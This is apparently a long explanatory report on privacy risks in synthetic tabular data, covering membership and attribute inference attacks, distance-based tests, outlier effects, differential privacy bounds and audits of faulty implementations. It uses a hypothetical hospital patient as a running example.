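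In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues checked how much the vulnerability score misses by attacking each of 1,000 Adult records they had used to train a Bayesian network. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54. Testing only the 100 records with the highest vulnerability scores would have missed at least half of the 200. The score is good for choosing the first targets, but a patient with a low score may still be at risk.

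### A second average, over tables

Even a test aimed at one person can hide her risk. The usual membership game averages her risk over many possible tables, but the hospital will publish data from only one.

Suppose one person in 1,000 in the population shares Marta's age band, tumour group and HIV status, but nobody else in the hospital's real table does. An attacker who counts matching rows in the release then has an AUC of 0.82. The usual game averages over randomly drawn tables. About 37% of these contain nobody else with her combination, another 37% contain one other person, and the rest contain two or more. Over all these tables, the same attack has an AUC of about 0.69. If the hospital treats anyone above 0.8 as high-risk, the usual game fails to identify Marta as high-risk.

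Guépin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They called a record high-risk if its AUC was above 0.8 in the game that keeps the real table fixed. With Synthpop, the usual game classified 94% of these records as low-risk on both Adult and UK census data. With a Bayesian network, it misclassified 73% on Adult and 67% on the UK census.

Most of the errors are smaller than these percentages suggest. For Synthpop on Adult, the two AUCs typically differed by about 0.07, so many of the missed records probably fell just short of the limit. The largest difference was 0.26. The percentages also leave out cases where the usual game overstates the risk, which can happen when a person who would stand out in most tables has close neighbours in this one.

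Guépin and colleagues suspect that small tables are affected most, because whether someone is an outlier changes more from one small sample to the next. An image classifier they trained on 10,000 photos had a miss rate of 40%, which fits this idea, but they did not have the resources to test it properly. For a hospital with 1,000 patients, it seems clear that the game should use the real table.

### The distance test

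Many organisations avoid the cost of attacks by measuring how similar the synthetic rows are to the real ones. The most common measure is the distance to closest record (DCR), and companies such as Mostly AI and Syntho have used it to support privacy claims about their products. The hospital needs a holdout group of real patients whose records the generator has not seen. The test then has three steps:

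1. For each synthetic row, find the distance to the nearest training record.
2. For each holdout patient, find the distance to the nearest training record.
3. Take the 5th percentile of each list. The release passes if the synthetic figure is at least as large as the holdout figure.

The test checks whether synthetic rows lie no closer to the hospital's patients than new patients would. It takes less than a second, but it can miss exact copies of real patients. With 1,000 synthetic rows, the 5th percentile is roughly the 50th smallest distance, so a release with 40 copies can pass. The test does not work at all on tables with few, coarse columns. If more than 5% of the holdout patients have an exact double in the training data, the holdout figure is 0. No distance can be smaller than 0, so every release passes, including the raw table.

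Some organisations therefore add two more checks. One counts synthetic rows that are identical to training records, which would catch the raw table. The other compares each synthetic row's distance to the nearest training record with its distance to the second nearest.

Yao and colleagues tested whether releases that pass similarity tests are safe. They combined three datasets with three generators (separate column counts, a Bayesian network and CTGAN) to make nine setups. In each, they attacked the 100 records with the highest vulnerability scores, using 1,000 shadow models and 1,000 test releases per record. In seven of the nine setups, every release passed the distance test and both extra checks. Yet in most setups the attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for a large share of the targets, and for some it was above 0.8.

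The few failures did not help to find the leaks either. For the Bayesian network on UK census data, 12% of releases failed at least one of the three checks, but the attack worked just as well when the researchers kept only the releases that passed. They also varied the percentile in one setup, the Bayesian network trained on Adult, and every release passed at every percentile from 0 to 10.

Diffusion models gave similar results. The researchers trained ten TabDDPM and ten ClavaDDPM models, and all twenty releases passed the distance test. They then ran the winning attacks from the MIDST competition. The white-box version found more than 20% of members without any false positives on all ten TabDDPM datasets and on more than half of the ClavaDDPM ones. The black-box version found more than 5% on most datasets and more than 10% on some. With 200 non-members per model, random guessing would find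 about 0.5% of members before its first false positive.

Papers on new generators often report the average distance instead of a pass or fail and treat a larger average as better privacy, as Kotelnikov and colleagues did for TabDDPM. Yao and colleagues found no relationship between the average distance and the attack's success for the Bayesian network on Adult. For the diffusion models, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, whereas a useful measure of privacy should have correlated negatively with leakage. With only ten datasets per model, Yao and colleagues could have missed a moderate relationship.

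### Why a better distance would not fix it

The most exposed record in these experiments belonged to the only person in the Adult dataset with "Holland-Netherlands" as native country. The value appeared in 92% of releases when CTGAN trained on this record and in none when it did not. An attacker can therefore get an advantage of 0.92 just by checking for the value. Sampling from separate column counts would reproduce a unique value in 63% of releases of this size, so CTGAN's extra training on rare values probably made the leak worse.

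All of these releases passed the distance test. Native country is one of 15 columns, and the distance gives it no more weight than any other. A synthetic row can contain the revealing value and differ from the target in every other column. The rows with this value were not the closest to the target record.

Adding a check for unique values would catch only this kind of leak. It would miss the man with breast cancer, because each of his values is common. The designer of a distance measure has to decide in advance what a leak looks like, whereas a shadow-model attack learns from examples which features of a release change when the target is present.

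The distance test also covers only one release, but privacy depends on how that release would have differed without a given person. A synthetic row that exactly copies a typical record can therefore be harmless, and one that is far from every real record can still reveal that the Dutch respondent took part.

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues reach a more favourable view of distance measures. They made releases unsafe, by mixing in real records or by overfitting the generator, and checked whether each measure rose. DCR rose reliably, for example from almost 0 to 0.53 for an overfitted language-model generator on Adult. It also agreed closely with several attacks that use only the release, took less computation than most of them, and varied less.

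The two sets of results are compatible. Mixing in real records or overfitting a generator makes many synthetic rows too similar to real ones, which a distance measure can detect well. The distance measures also agree with the attacks partly because all the measures rise when the researchers add more risk. This doesn't show that they would agree about a release where the generator works normally but exposes five people. A hospital can use DCR to catch a broken generator, but passing the test doesn't justify publishing the data.

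### What two training runs can detect

ReMIA, the test by Scassola and colleagues, is a compromise between distance measures and shadow models. It trains the generator once on each of two sets of real records, then checks whether a classifier that can tell the two synthetic releases apart can also tell apart the real records behind them.

The two training sets can share some records, which helps a hospital with little data. With 1,000 patients, the hospital could put 333 in both sets and divide the rest equally, so that each run trains on about 667 patients. Scores from this version closely matched those from the version with no shared records (a rank correlation of 0.94). The classifier is deliberately trained until it overfits and can tell the two releases apart almost perfectly, because by then it has learned the small peculiarities that each release inherited from its training records.

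The table compares scores on the Adult dataset. The DCR score here is the share of training records that lie closer to the release than to a holdout set, so a score above 0.5 suggests a leak. The other two columns are AUCs.

| Generator | DCR | ReMIA | Shadow models, very unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Synthpop | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Bayesian network with very weak differential privacy (ε = 1,000) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
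| ARF | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| CTGAN | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The third row shows how misleading DCR can be. Noise makes the synthetic records less realistic and so moves them away from all the real ones, which lowers the DCR score to 0.34. But the very unusual record remains almost as exposed as it was under the ordinary Bayesian network.

ReMIA is much more sensitive than DCR. Of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, ReMIA scored above 0.5 in every repetition for 24, DOMIAS for 22 and DCR for 3. Most combinations had four repetitions, so random guessing would score above 0.5 every time for only two or three of them.

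ReMIA can still understate the risk to the few most exposed people because its score, like the mean advantage, averages over all the records. The shadow-model attack on a very unusual record detected a risk in 19 of the 21 combinations where running it was feasible, and its AUC was on average 16 points higher than ReMIA's. Scassola and colleagues suggest focusing the test on outliers as future work. The hospital could try this without further training runs by scoring the classifier only on patients with high vulnerability scores, but nobody has yet shown that this solves the problem.

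### Who is exposed under each generator

Two releases with similar average scores can expose different people. Golob and colleagues broke down their attribute inference results on 10,000 records from the Adult dataset by person. They labelled a tenth of the people as outliers because their quasi-identifiers were unusual, regardless of their hidden values, and divided the outliers' mean score by everyone else's.

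The table shows this ratio and the mean scores for four racial groups under a random forest attack. The scores give extra weight to rare values within each person's record, so they can be compared with each other but not with the scores reported earlier.

| Release | Outliers' score ÷ others' score | White (85.3% of records) | Black (9.9%) | Asian or Pacific Islander (3.1%) | American Indian or Alaska Native (1.1%) |
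|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 2.3 | 29.8 | 61.0 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| TabDDPM | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Synthpop | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| MST (ε = 1) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

With TabDDPM, all three minority groups in the table were more exposed than white people. American Indians and Alaska Natives scored seven times as high as white people. Few synthetic rows share a small group's quasi-identifiers, so those that do are more likely to trace back to one real person. Not every small group is more exposed, since the 0.7% of people recorded as "Other" scored only 0.9. TabDDPM's overall mean of 1.4 is slightly below Synthpop's 1.6, so a hospital that compared only the means would choose the generator that exposes minorities more.

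In Golob and colleagues' results, cell suppression protected the smallest groups because it blanked out most of their values. The most exposed groups were Black people and Asians or Pacific Islanders, minorities large enough to keep many of their values in the release. Outliers as a whole were more than twice as exposed as everyone else. Women scored 42.2 and men 28.8. These results only partly fit the paper's summary that cell suppression protects rare people and exposes the majority.

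The pattern seems to depend on the release method rather than the attack. With other attacks, from simple classifiers to CoBP-RA, the ratio stayed near 2.2 for cell suppression, between 2.6 and 2.9 for TabDDPM, and between 0.9 and 1.3 for Synthpop. A stronger attacker learns more on average, but the same kinds of people are still the easiest to attack.

Synthpop's even result holds only for attribute inference. In the membership tests by Meeus and colleagues, attacks on Synthpop had an average AUC of 0.80 for the most isolated people in the Adult data, against 0.61 for random people. A generator can therefore reveal the hidden attributes of unusual and typical people equally well and still make it much easier to tell whether the unusual ones were in the original data. The hospital has to look at the distribution of risk separately for each attack.

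### What happens when the outliers are removed

If a few patients carry most of the risk, the hospital might leave them out. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues removed the most unusual 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of records, retrained the generators and repeated their attacks. Most of the attacks became much weaker on Texas hospital data, but only DOMIAS did on Adult and the 1940 US census. The researchers suggest that removing records helped more on the Texas data because most of its columns are categorical and many have few possible values, which makes outliers easy targets for many kinds of attack.

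We would expect attacks to weaken once the easiest targets are gone, whether or not the remaining patients are safer. The attack scores describe the whole table, so they could fall even if some of those patients became more exposed.

The counting example shows how that can happen. Suppose Lena is the only other patient with Marta's age band, tumour group and HIV status. When both are in the training data, we expect two matching rows in the release. We would expect one if Lena's record were missing, so the attacker's advantage against her is 0.33. If the hospital removes Marta's record to protect her, Lena becomes the only patient with that combination. We then expect one matching row with Lena's record and none without it, so the advantage against her rises to 0.63.

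Carlini and colleagues found that removing the most exposed layer of records from a training set exposes another layer, which they call the onion effect. They deleted the 5,000 most exposed photos from CIFAR-10, trained new classifiers on the other 45,000 and attacked again. The true positive rate fell from 1.5% on the full dataset to 0.6%. Before the deletion, the rate for those same 45,000 photos had been only 0.1%, so removing the outliers reduced the overall risk but left the remaining photos about six times as exposed as before.

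The researchers concluded that some ordinary records, like Lena's, become outliers once the more extreme ones are gone. They ruled out several simpler explanations. Random error was too small, since two independent sets of 100,000 classifiers agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photos. The smaller training set was not the cause, because deleting 5,000 random photos left the attack's success nearly unchanged. The effect also remained after the researchers removed duplicate photos. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility, and Fairness in Image Classification* (2024) found the same effect after removing three successive layers of outliers, with some loss of accuracy.

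Both studies used image classifiers, and Meeus and colleagues left open whether the effect also occurs with synthetic data. The counting example suggests that it can, at least for generators that reproduce the frequencies of rare combinations. The effect also matters when patients withdraw. If Marta asks the hospital to delete her record and it retrains the generator, Lena's passing result from last year no longer applies, and the hospital has to repeat the attack on the new release, targeting the remaining patients.

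## What differential privacy guarantees and what it delivers in practice

Differential privacy limits in advance what any attack can achieve against anyone in the table, including patients whom no vulnerability score would identify as at risk. A failed attack is evidence only about the patients and attack methods that the hospital tested.

### The definition, one "every" at a time

A generator M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of tables D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

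P(M(D) falls in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) falls in S)

The probabilities come from the generator's own randomness, such as the noise it adds while it learns.

The inequality holds for every pair of tables that differ by one record, so the hospital doesn't have to work out who is unusual. One such pair is the real table with and without Marta's record. Another is the table after Marta has withdrawn, with and without Lena's record. Removing Marta made Lena easier to attack under an ordinary counting generator, but under differential privacy the same limit applies to both of them.

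The inequality must also hold for every set of outputs. One such set is all releases that contain a cardiac sarcoma. A generator that uses separate column counts produces a release in this set 63% of the time if Marta is in the table and never if she is not. No value of ε satisfies 0.63 ≤ e^ε × 0, so this generator has no guarantee. A private generator must either never produce cardiac sarcomas or sometimes produce them when the hospital has no such patient.

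Together these conditions cover every attacker. Any membership attack is a rule for labeling each release "member" or "non-member", and the releases labeled "member" form a set S. The attacker may know every other row, because the inequality compares two fully specified tables.

Many generators satisfy a weaker version, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. If δ is too large, the guarantee can be worthless. Suppose a procedure picks one of the 1,000 patients at random and publishes her real row. If D′ is D with one person's record replaced by another's, this procedure satisfies the weaker version with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. The hospital therefore needs a δ far below one divided by the number of patients.

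It also has to check what "differ in one record" means in its software. Some generators count adding or removing a record as one change, and others count replacing one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so ε = 1 in the first sense guarantees only ε = 2 in the second. If Marta has five rows, one for each visit, a guarantee of ε = 1 per row gives her only ε = 5.

### Why more synthetic rows cost nothing further

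In most private generators, the guarantee covers the fitted parameters, and the synthetic rows come from those parameters alone. The guarantee already limits what someone with the parameters could learn, including by generating a million rows and attacking them, so publishing those rows doesn't require a larger ε. The same is true of anything else people compute from the output without going back to the real table, a property called post-processing.

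Extra rows can still help an attacker, as they did in the earlier counting example. They may bring an attack closer to the limit that differential privacy sets, but not past it.

Fitting another generator to the same patients uses the real table again, so the values of ε add up. If a patient is in five yearly releases with ε = 1 each, their overall guarantee is only ε = 5.

### How MST builds a private table

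McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*, describe MST, the generator that measures just enough pairs of columns to link them all. An earlier version won a 2018 competition run by NIST. For the hospital's table, MST would work as follows:

1. Count how often each value occurs in each column, and add random noise from a bell curve to every count.
2. Merge the values whose noisy counts are too small to trust into "other".
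3. Compare the real counts for each pair of columns with what the single columns would predict if they were unrelated. A large difference means a strong link.
4. Pick four pairs that connect the five columns. The choice is random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to a multiple of the difference, so strong links usually win but no single patient decides the outcome.
5. Count the combinations of values in the chosen pairs, and add noise again.
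6. Find the probability distribution whose counts come closest to all the noisy ones.
7. Generate rows from that distribution, replacing each "other" with one of the merged values.

Only the counting and the choice of pairs use real records. Choosing the pairs uses a third of the privacy budget, and the noisy counts use the rest.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and an even split between the two rounds of counting, the paper's formulas give noise of about 19 patients either way on each single-column count. MST merges values whose noisy counts are below three times that amount, or 57. The chance that "cardiac sarcoma" is not merged is 0.16% if Marta is in the table and 0.13% if she is not. The release will probably contain a few cardiac sarcomas in either case, because MST ends by assigning the merged records evenly among the original values. The insurer can therefore learn almost nothing about Marta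 from these cases, but cancer researchers can also learn almost nothing about cardiac sarcomas from them.

McKenna and colleagues show the effect of noise on 1,000 rows of 1940 census data, using a standard deviation of 50. These are four of the counts:

| Group | True count | With noise | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the labour force | 316 | 244 | 255 |
| Women in the labour force | 23 | −21 | 0 |
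| Men not in the labour force | 65 | 125 | 122 |
| Women not in the labour force | 282 | 318 | 315 |

Fitting removes the impossible negative count and makes the tables agree with each other. Before fitting, one noisy table implied 443 people outside the labour force and another 458. Afterwards, both implied 437. Fitting also brought the counts somewhat closer to the true values overall, but the 23 working women no longer appear in the tables.

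### From ε to the attacker's best result

We can now work out how well the insurer could do in the membership game. Let D be the table with Marta and D′ the table without her. If S is the set of releases for which the insurer guesses "member", the definition gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

Swapping the two tables and taking the releases for which the insurer guesses "non-member" gives

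1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate)

Adding the two lines, and writing A for the advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε × (1 − A). Solving for A gives

A ≤ (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

This is tighter than the limit of e^ε − 1 that Stadler and colleagues used. At ε = 0.1 it allows an advantage of 0.05 instead of 0.11.

The first inequality also limits what a "member" guess can reveal. Such a guess multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the two rates. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), that ratio is at most e^ε, and the table gives the resulting limits.

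| ε | Highest possible advantage | Highest probability after a "member" guess, from a prior of 1% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2.2 | 0.80 | 8.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

At ε = 1, an insurer who thinks there is a 1% chance that Marta was a patient can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%, whatever the attack. At ε = 10, the insurer could become almost certain without violating the guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues report that developers of neural networks commonly treat any ε below 10 as acceptable. A release at ε = 10 may still be hard to attack, but the hospital has little reason to think so from the guarantee alone.

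### Limits on attribute inference and reconstruction

Marta's colleague wants her HIV status, not her membership. Kulynych and colleagues show that one formula limits attribute inference, full reconstruction and singling out a person by a description that fits only them. It uses the trade-off curve f. For each false positive rate, f gives the lowest false negative rate that any membership attack could achieve. The limit is

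chance of success with the release ≤ 1 − f(chance of success without it)

To see why, suppose the generator had never seen Marta's record. The colleague's guess about her would be right only as often as a guess made without the release, since we assume the colleague already knows all the other records. If the guess is right more often when her record is included, that difference is evidence of membership. The success rate without the release therefore serves as a false positive rate, and the success rate with the release can't exceed the best true positive rate.

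Suppose the colleague could guess Marta's birthplace correctly 1% of the time without the release. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the release can raise this to at most 2.7%, the same limit as for membership. By this formula, a 50% chance of guessing correctly can rise to at most 82%. Kulynych and colleagues show that a more specific analysis gives tighter upper limits for yes/no attributes.

Earlier calculations often started from a single pair of ε and δ, which describes bell-curve noise poorly. With such noise, most outputs are nearly as likely without a given record as with it, and only rare, extreme outputs come near the factor e^ε. Calculations from a single pair treat those extreme outputs as typical. The trade-off curve covers every level of error, so it preserves the difference between typical and extreme outputs.

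The difference is large for the state-level data of the 2020 US census, which has ε = 10.6 at a δ of one in ten billion. Under the standard calculation, an attacker's success rate could rise by more than 99 percentage points. The limit falls to 73 points with a calculation based on a variant called Rényi differential privacy, and to 52 with the trade-off curve. With the tighter calculation, a developer can add less noise for the same limit on risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text classification task.

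These figures assume the worst possible baseline. Kulynych and colleagues put the possible gain at almost nothing for an attacker who wants to know whether somebody has a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because always guessing "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, so even an attacker who learned everyone's true status would gain only 0.01 percentage points.

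### How an attack can disprove a guarantee

All these limits assume that the software does what the mathematics describes. An audit tests this by running an attack and working backwards. Since the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, a successful attack proves that

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

If an attack finds 60% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members, ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8. A hospital that bought the software with a promise of ε = 1 would know from this result that the promise is false.

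To allow for chance, an auditor calculates ε from the highest error rates consistent with the results, which limits the ε an audit can prove. Even an attack that makes no errors in 1,000 runs with the target and 1,000 without shows only that ε is at least about 5.6. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) note in *What do you want from theory alone?* that auditing a claim of ε = 10 this way takes millions of runs. Audits designed for bell-curve noise need far fewer because they use the known shape of the trade-off curve.

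Audits matter most when the claimed ε is large. *How to DP-fy Your Data (2025)*, a practical guide, recommends them for models trained at values such as ε = 10, where the formal limit gives little information about the risk in practice.

### Auditing with a single training run

Thousands of training runs are out of reach for a large neural generator. A one-run audit plants many canaries at once instead. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, describe the procedure:

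1. The auditor prepares many pairs of canaries and flips a coin for each pair to decide which one goes into the training data.
2. The auditor trains the generator once.
3. For each pair, an attacker guesses which canary went in, or abstains.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

If a record has an even chance of being in the training data, an attacker's guess about whether it was included is right with probability at most e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1) under ε-differential privacy, which is 73% at ε = 1. If the attacker gets 90 of 100 such guesses right, ε is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence. Steinke and others proved in 2023 that this kind of bound holds even when all the guesses come from the same training run.

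A valid bound can still be far too low. Keinan and colleagues identify three situations in which even the best one-run audit misses a leak, and illustrate each with a procedure that has no privacy guarantee at any ε:

- **Few victims.** A procedure publishes one random patient's row. The attacker is certain about that patient but has to guess blindly about the others, so the overall score looks like luck.
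- **Rare disasters.** A procedure publishes the whole table once in a thousand runs and nothing otherwise. A single run will almost certainly miss this.
- **Interference.** A procedure publishes only whether the number of HIV-positive patients is odd or even. Someone who knows everyone else's status can work out Marta's, but an auditor who has randomized all the records at once learns nothing about any of them.

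Interference is a particular concern for generators built on counts because each count combines many people's records. A one-run audit can also miss a few vulnerable records because it averages over many, so a hospital concerned about a single patient, such as Marta, should not rely on one.

Researchers are trying to narrow these gaps. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission (2025)* treats the coin flips as a message sent through a noisy channel to work out when a one-run audit can succeed. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent (2025)* adjusts canary images pixel by pixel to make them easier to detect, and *Detectability without Interference (2026)* selects canaries that interfere less with each other. *Let's Ask Gauss (2026)* gets more information from one run by using the near-bell-curve distribution of canary scores.

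The choice of canaries also matters for Private Evolution, which makes synthetic data by using noisy votes based on private records to evaluate an existing model's output. *Canaries in the Bank (2026)* reports that practical attacks on this method fell well short of the theoretical limit, and that using datasets of highly random text narrowed the gap.

### Software that broke its promise

Stadler and colleagues found the best-known fault when they attacked two generators with a claimed ε of 0.1. The attacker's advantage should have been close to zero, but two of their five hospital outliers had almost no protection. The software read the range of each numerical column and the possible values of each categorical one from the real table, and noise added in later steps could not hide what this revealed. If the list of tumour types contains "cardiac sarcoma" only when Marta is a patient, the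 insurer can detect her from the list. After the researchers supplied the ranges and categories separately, most of the outliers' results fell within the limit.

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro audited six implementations of three generators, including DPWGAN, a GAN trained with noise. They trained 10,000 generators for each experiment. This took between 35 minutes and 14 hours on a 32-core server for the four implementations they timed.

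| Generator and implementation | Faults |
|---|---|
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer | read categories and ranges from the real table; too little noise in an older version |
| PrivBayes, Hazy | read categories and ranges from the real table |
| MST, SmartNoise | read categories and ranges from the real table |
| DPWGAN, Synthcity | read categories and ranges from the real table; reused the same random seed |
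| DPWGAN, NIST competition entry | stopped training at a point that depended on the exact number of records |
| MST, NIST competition entry | none found in this audit |

Four of the six therefore had the fault that Stadler and colleagues had described. An attack based on counting queries had AUCs of at least 0.95 against these four, using only the released data. A distance attack detected only 7 of the 16 violations that counting queries detected, and did about as well as guessing on the other 9.

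The remaining faults were harder to spot. Reusing a random seed made the noise identical in every run, so it hid nothing. The older version of DataSynthesizer added about half the noise it should have, and the audit measured an ε of about 2.0 when the claimed value was 1, and 3.9 when it was 2. Experts had checked the DPWGAN competition entry by hand and approved it, but it had a fault that appeared only with small ε and an unusual setting that processed one record at a time. Under those conditions, the audit measured an ε of 35.8 against a claimed 0.1.

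The researchers reported the faults to the developers in February 2024. By May, Hazy had added a warning for users, but the latest version of Synthcity still had both of its faults. The other developers had not replied. A hospital should therefore ask where the software gets its categories and ranges. A published list of tumour types is safe because it would be the same without Marta's record. Safe ranges for costs or blood tests are harder to find, since the hospital may have no public data that fits its patients.

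### How close real attacks come to the limit

When the software had no obvious fault, ordinary attacks fell far short of the theoretical limit. For MST with a claimed ε of 4, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0 from the synthetic data alone. They measured about 3 only by reading the generator's noisy counts and building artificial tables of a few records to maximize the target's influence.

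At ε = 1, earlier audits of MST had detected no leakage. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) closed most of the gap between the leakage audits detected and the maximum the guarantee allows. The paper also covers AIM, a related generator that chooses step by step which combinations of columns to measure. In the test, an attacker who saw both the noisy counts and the synthetic rows had to tell which of two tables the generator had used. One table held ten identical records, and the other held the same ten plus one record that differed from them in every column.

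They expressed the result as a number μ. A guarantee of μ means that telling the two tables apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single measurement comes from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in these generators implied μ = 0.45, and the attack showed that μ was at least 0.43. A μ of 0.45 limits the advantage to about 0.18, and the attack came within 0.01 of that limit. The pair ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 alone would have allowed an advantage of 0.47, which again shows how pessimistic a single pair can be.

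The audit suggests that the earlier zeros came from weak tests. Some used an unstable method to choose the attack's threshold, which produced so many false positives that the bound fell to zero. But the audit's main test measured only single columns and left out the private choice of column pairs, so it checked MST's noise and not the whole generator. It also provides little evidence of what the insurer could learn, because the insurer faces a realistic table of patients and sees only the synthetic rows.

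### What happens as ε grows

Golob and colleagues ran attribute inference attacks on six private generators with ε from 0.1 to 1,000. On 10,000 rows of Adult, a random forest did as follows against MST:

| ε | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference score | 16.0 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 25.4 |

The other generators showed much the same pattern. Averaged over three attacks, the score rose by 5.7 to 11.4 points between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, depending on the generator. Between ε = 10 and ε = 1,000, the change ranged from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 3.4 points.

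The scores level off because a generator can reveal only the patterns it can store. MST stores counts for only a few pairs of columns. Once the noise is small enough for those counts to be accurate, reducing it further gives the attacker no new links between columns.

Membership inference doesn't level off in the same way. Golob and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on MST and PrivateGSD kept improving up to ε = 1,000. A membership attack needs only a small trace of one record, and a one-patient difference in a count is easier to see when a higher ε reduces the noise. Similarly, when Scassola and colleagues tested a Bayesian network, their attack on a very unusual record was close to guessing at ε = 10 but strong at ε = 1,000.

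A hospital that tested only attribute inference might therefore conclude that ε = 1,000 is about as safe as ε = 10, and expose its most unusual patients to membership attacks. The levelling off has also been observed only for these attacks and generators. Simple procedures can reveal a great deal at much lower values of ε. If each patient reports their true HIV status with probability 90% and the opposite otherwise, the procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2.2, yet anyone who reads a patient's answer will learn their true status nine times out of ten.

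### The price in accuracy

Strong privacy can make a release useless for some purposes. On California housing data, where every column is numerical, Golob and colleagues trained models on synthetic data and used them to predict real values. With MST or AIM at ε of 1 or less, the predictions were no better than always guessing the average. These generators have to sort numbers into bands, and at strict privacy settings the bands were very coarse. At ε of 10 or more, the models recovered about half the predictive value of the real data. Synthpop and TabDDPM, which have no privacy guarantee, did better but left people more exposed.

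The loss of accuracy is much smaller for large tables. In the NIST competition, the organisers tested generators on census data for two states with more than 200,000 records each. MST's average error was 0.12 at ε = 0.3 and 0.09 at ε = 8. The amount of noise in a count depends on ε and the number of counts, not on how many people are in the table. An error of 19 patients therefore has little effect on a count of 20,000 but can reduce a count of 20 to 1.

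This is also why the hospital can't expect the same results from its 1,000 patients. When Stadler and colleagues tested a Bayesian network on Texas hospital data, adding differential privacy likewise reduced accuracy far more with 1,000 records than with 5,000.

### Giving outliers more protection

The definition sets the same limit on privacy loss for everyone, but the loss for typical patients is usually far below it, while the loss for people like Marta may come close. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing the influence of unusual records on the generator, so that people with such records get a stricter limit than the rest.

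Their method first spends a tenth of the privacy budget on noisy counts for each column and scores every record by how rare its values are. Records below the 90th percentile keep a weight of 1. Above it, the weight falls as the score rises:

weight = e^(−γ × (score − threshold))

A larger γ makes the weights fall faster. The generator then learns from weighted statistics with Gaussian noise added. In this second stage, the limit on a person's privacy loss shrinks in proportion to their weight. With a total ε of 4, the scoring uses 0.4 and the learning uses 3.6. If Marta's weight is 0.25, her limit is 0.4 + 0.25 × 3.6 = 1.3, while a typical patient's remains 4. The hospital can lower Marta's limit this way without adding more noise for everyone.

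The measured benefit was small. On simulated data with planted outliers, the attacker's advantage against the most unusual tenth of records fell from 0.760 to 0.728 at ε = 4. Assigning the same weights at random worked less well, so targeting the right people helped. On real data, the method brought modest improvements for breast cancer records at higher values of ε, but no consistent improvement for the Adult dataset or a German credit dataset. The rarity score is calculated one column at a time, so it can miss people who are unusual only in their combination of values, such as the man with breast cancer.

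The experiments also chose γ by checking accuracy on private validation records, without counting these checks against the privacy budget. A hospital would have to fix γ in advance or choose it with a differentially private method. Marta's record would also carry a quarter of the weight of a typical patient's in any research based on the release. Asiaee and colleagues warn that this weighting may make the data less accurate for minority groups, and recommend that data holders report accuracy for each subgroup alongside the privacy results.

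## The case for and against the worst case as the target

Researchers who argue about worst-case privacy often mean different things by it. Differential privacy limits the risk to every person, in every possible table, against every attacker and for every output. A hospital could want some of these protections without the others, so each needs its own justification.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

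We can express what a release reveals about Marta's membership as a privacy loss:

loss = ln(probability of this release with her record ÷ probability of this release without it)

A loss of 0 means the release provides no evidence either way. The loss depends on the person, the other records in the table, what the attacker knows and which release the generator happens to produce.

The attacker's advantage can depend heavily on the person targeted. In the earlier example, it was 0.9 for ten patients, while the mean over all 1,000 patients was 0.009.

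Whether a patient is unusual depends on the other records in the table. Marta is easy to detect if nobody else shares her age band, tumour group and HIV status. Differential privacy has to hold even for the worst possible table, and for every patient there is a possible table in which nobody resembles her. It therefore protects the woman in her sixties with breast cancer as if she might be unique, although about 40 patients in the real table are like her.

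To see the effect of the attacker's knowledge, suppose the release has exactly one row with Marta's rare combination, and the insurer starts from a 50% chance that she was a patient. If the insurer knows that no other patient has this combination, it can be certain she was a patient. If it knows only that a table of this size contains one other such person on average, the probability rises to 58%.

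Because the generator is random, what the insurer learns about Marta depends on which release it sees. With separate column counts, if Marta is a member, 63% of releases contain a cardiac sarcoma, which proves her membership. The other 37% contain none, which lowers the insurer's estimate of the probability that she is a member from 50% to 27%. The advantage of 0.63 is an average over both kinds of release.

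The table shows which of these each common measure covers.

| Measure | Person | Other records | Attacker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to closest record | nobody in particular | the real table | none specified | the actual release |
| AUC of an attack on random members | average | the tables tested | as the tester assumes | the releases tested |
| Memorization gap | average | the real table | knows some attributes | the actual release |
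| Shadow-model attack on an outlier | one chosen person | average over random tables | knows the generator and has reference data | average |
| The same attack with the real table fixed | one chosen person | the real table | may know every other record | average |
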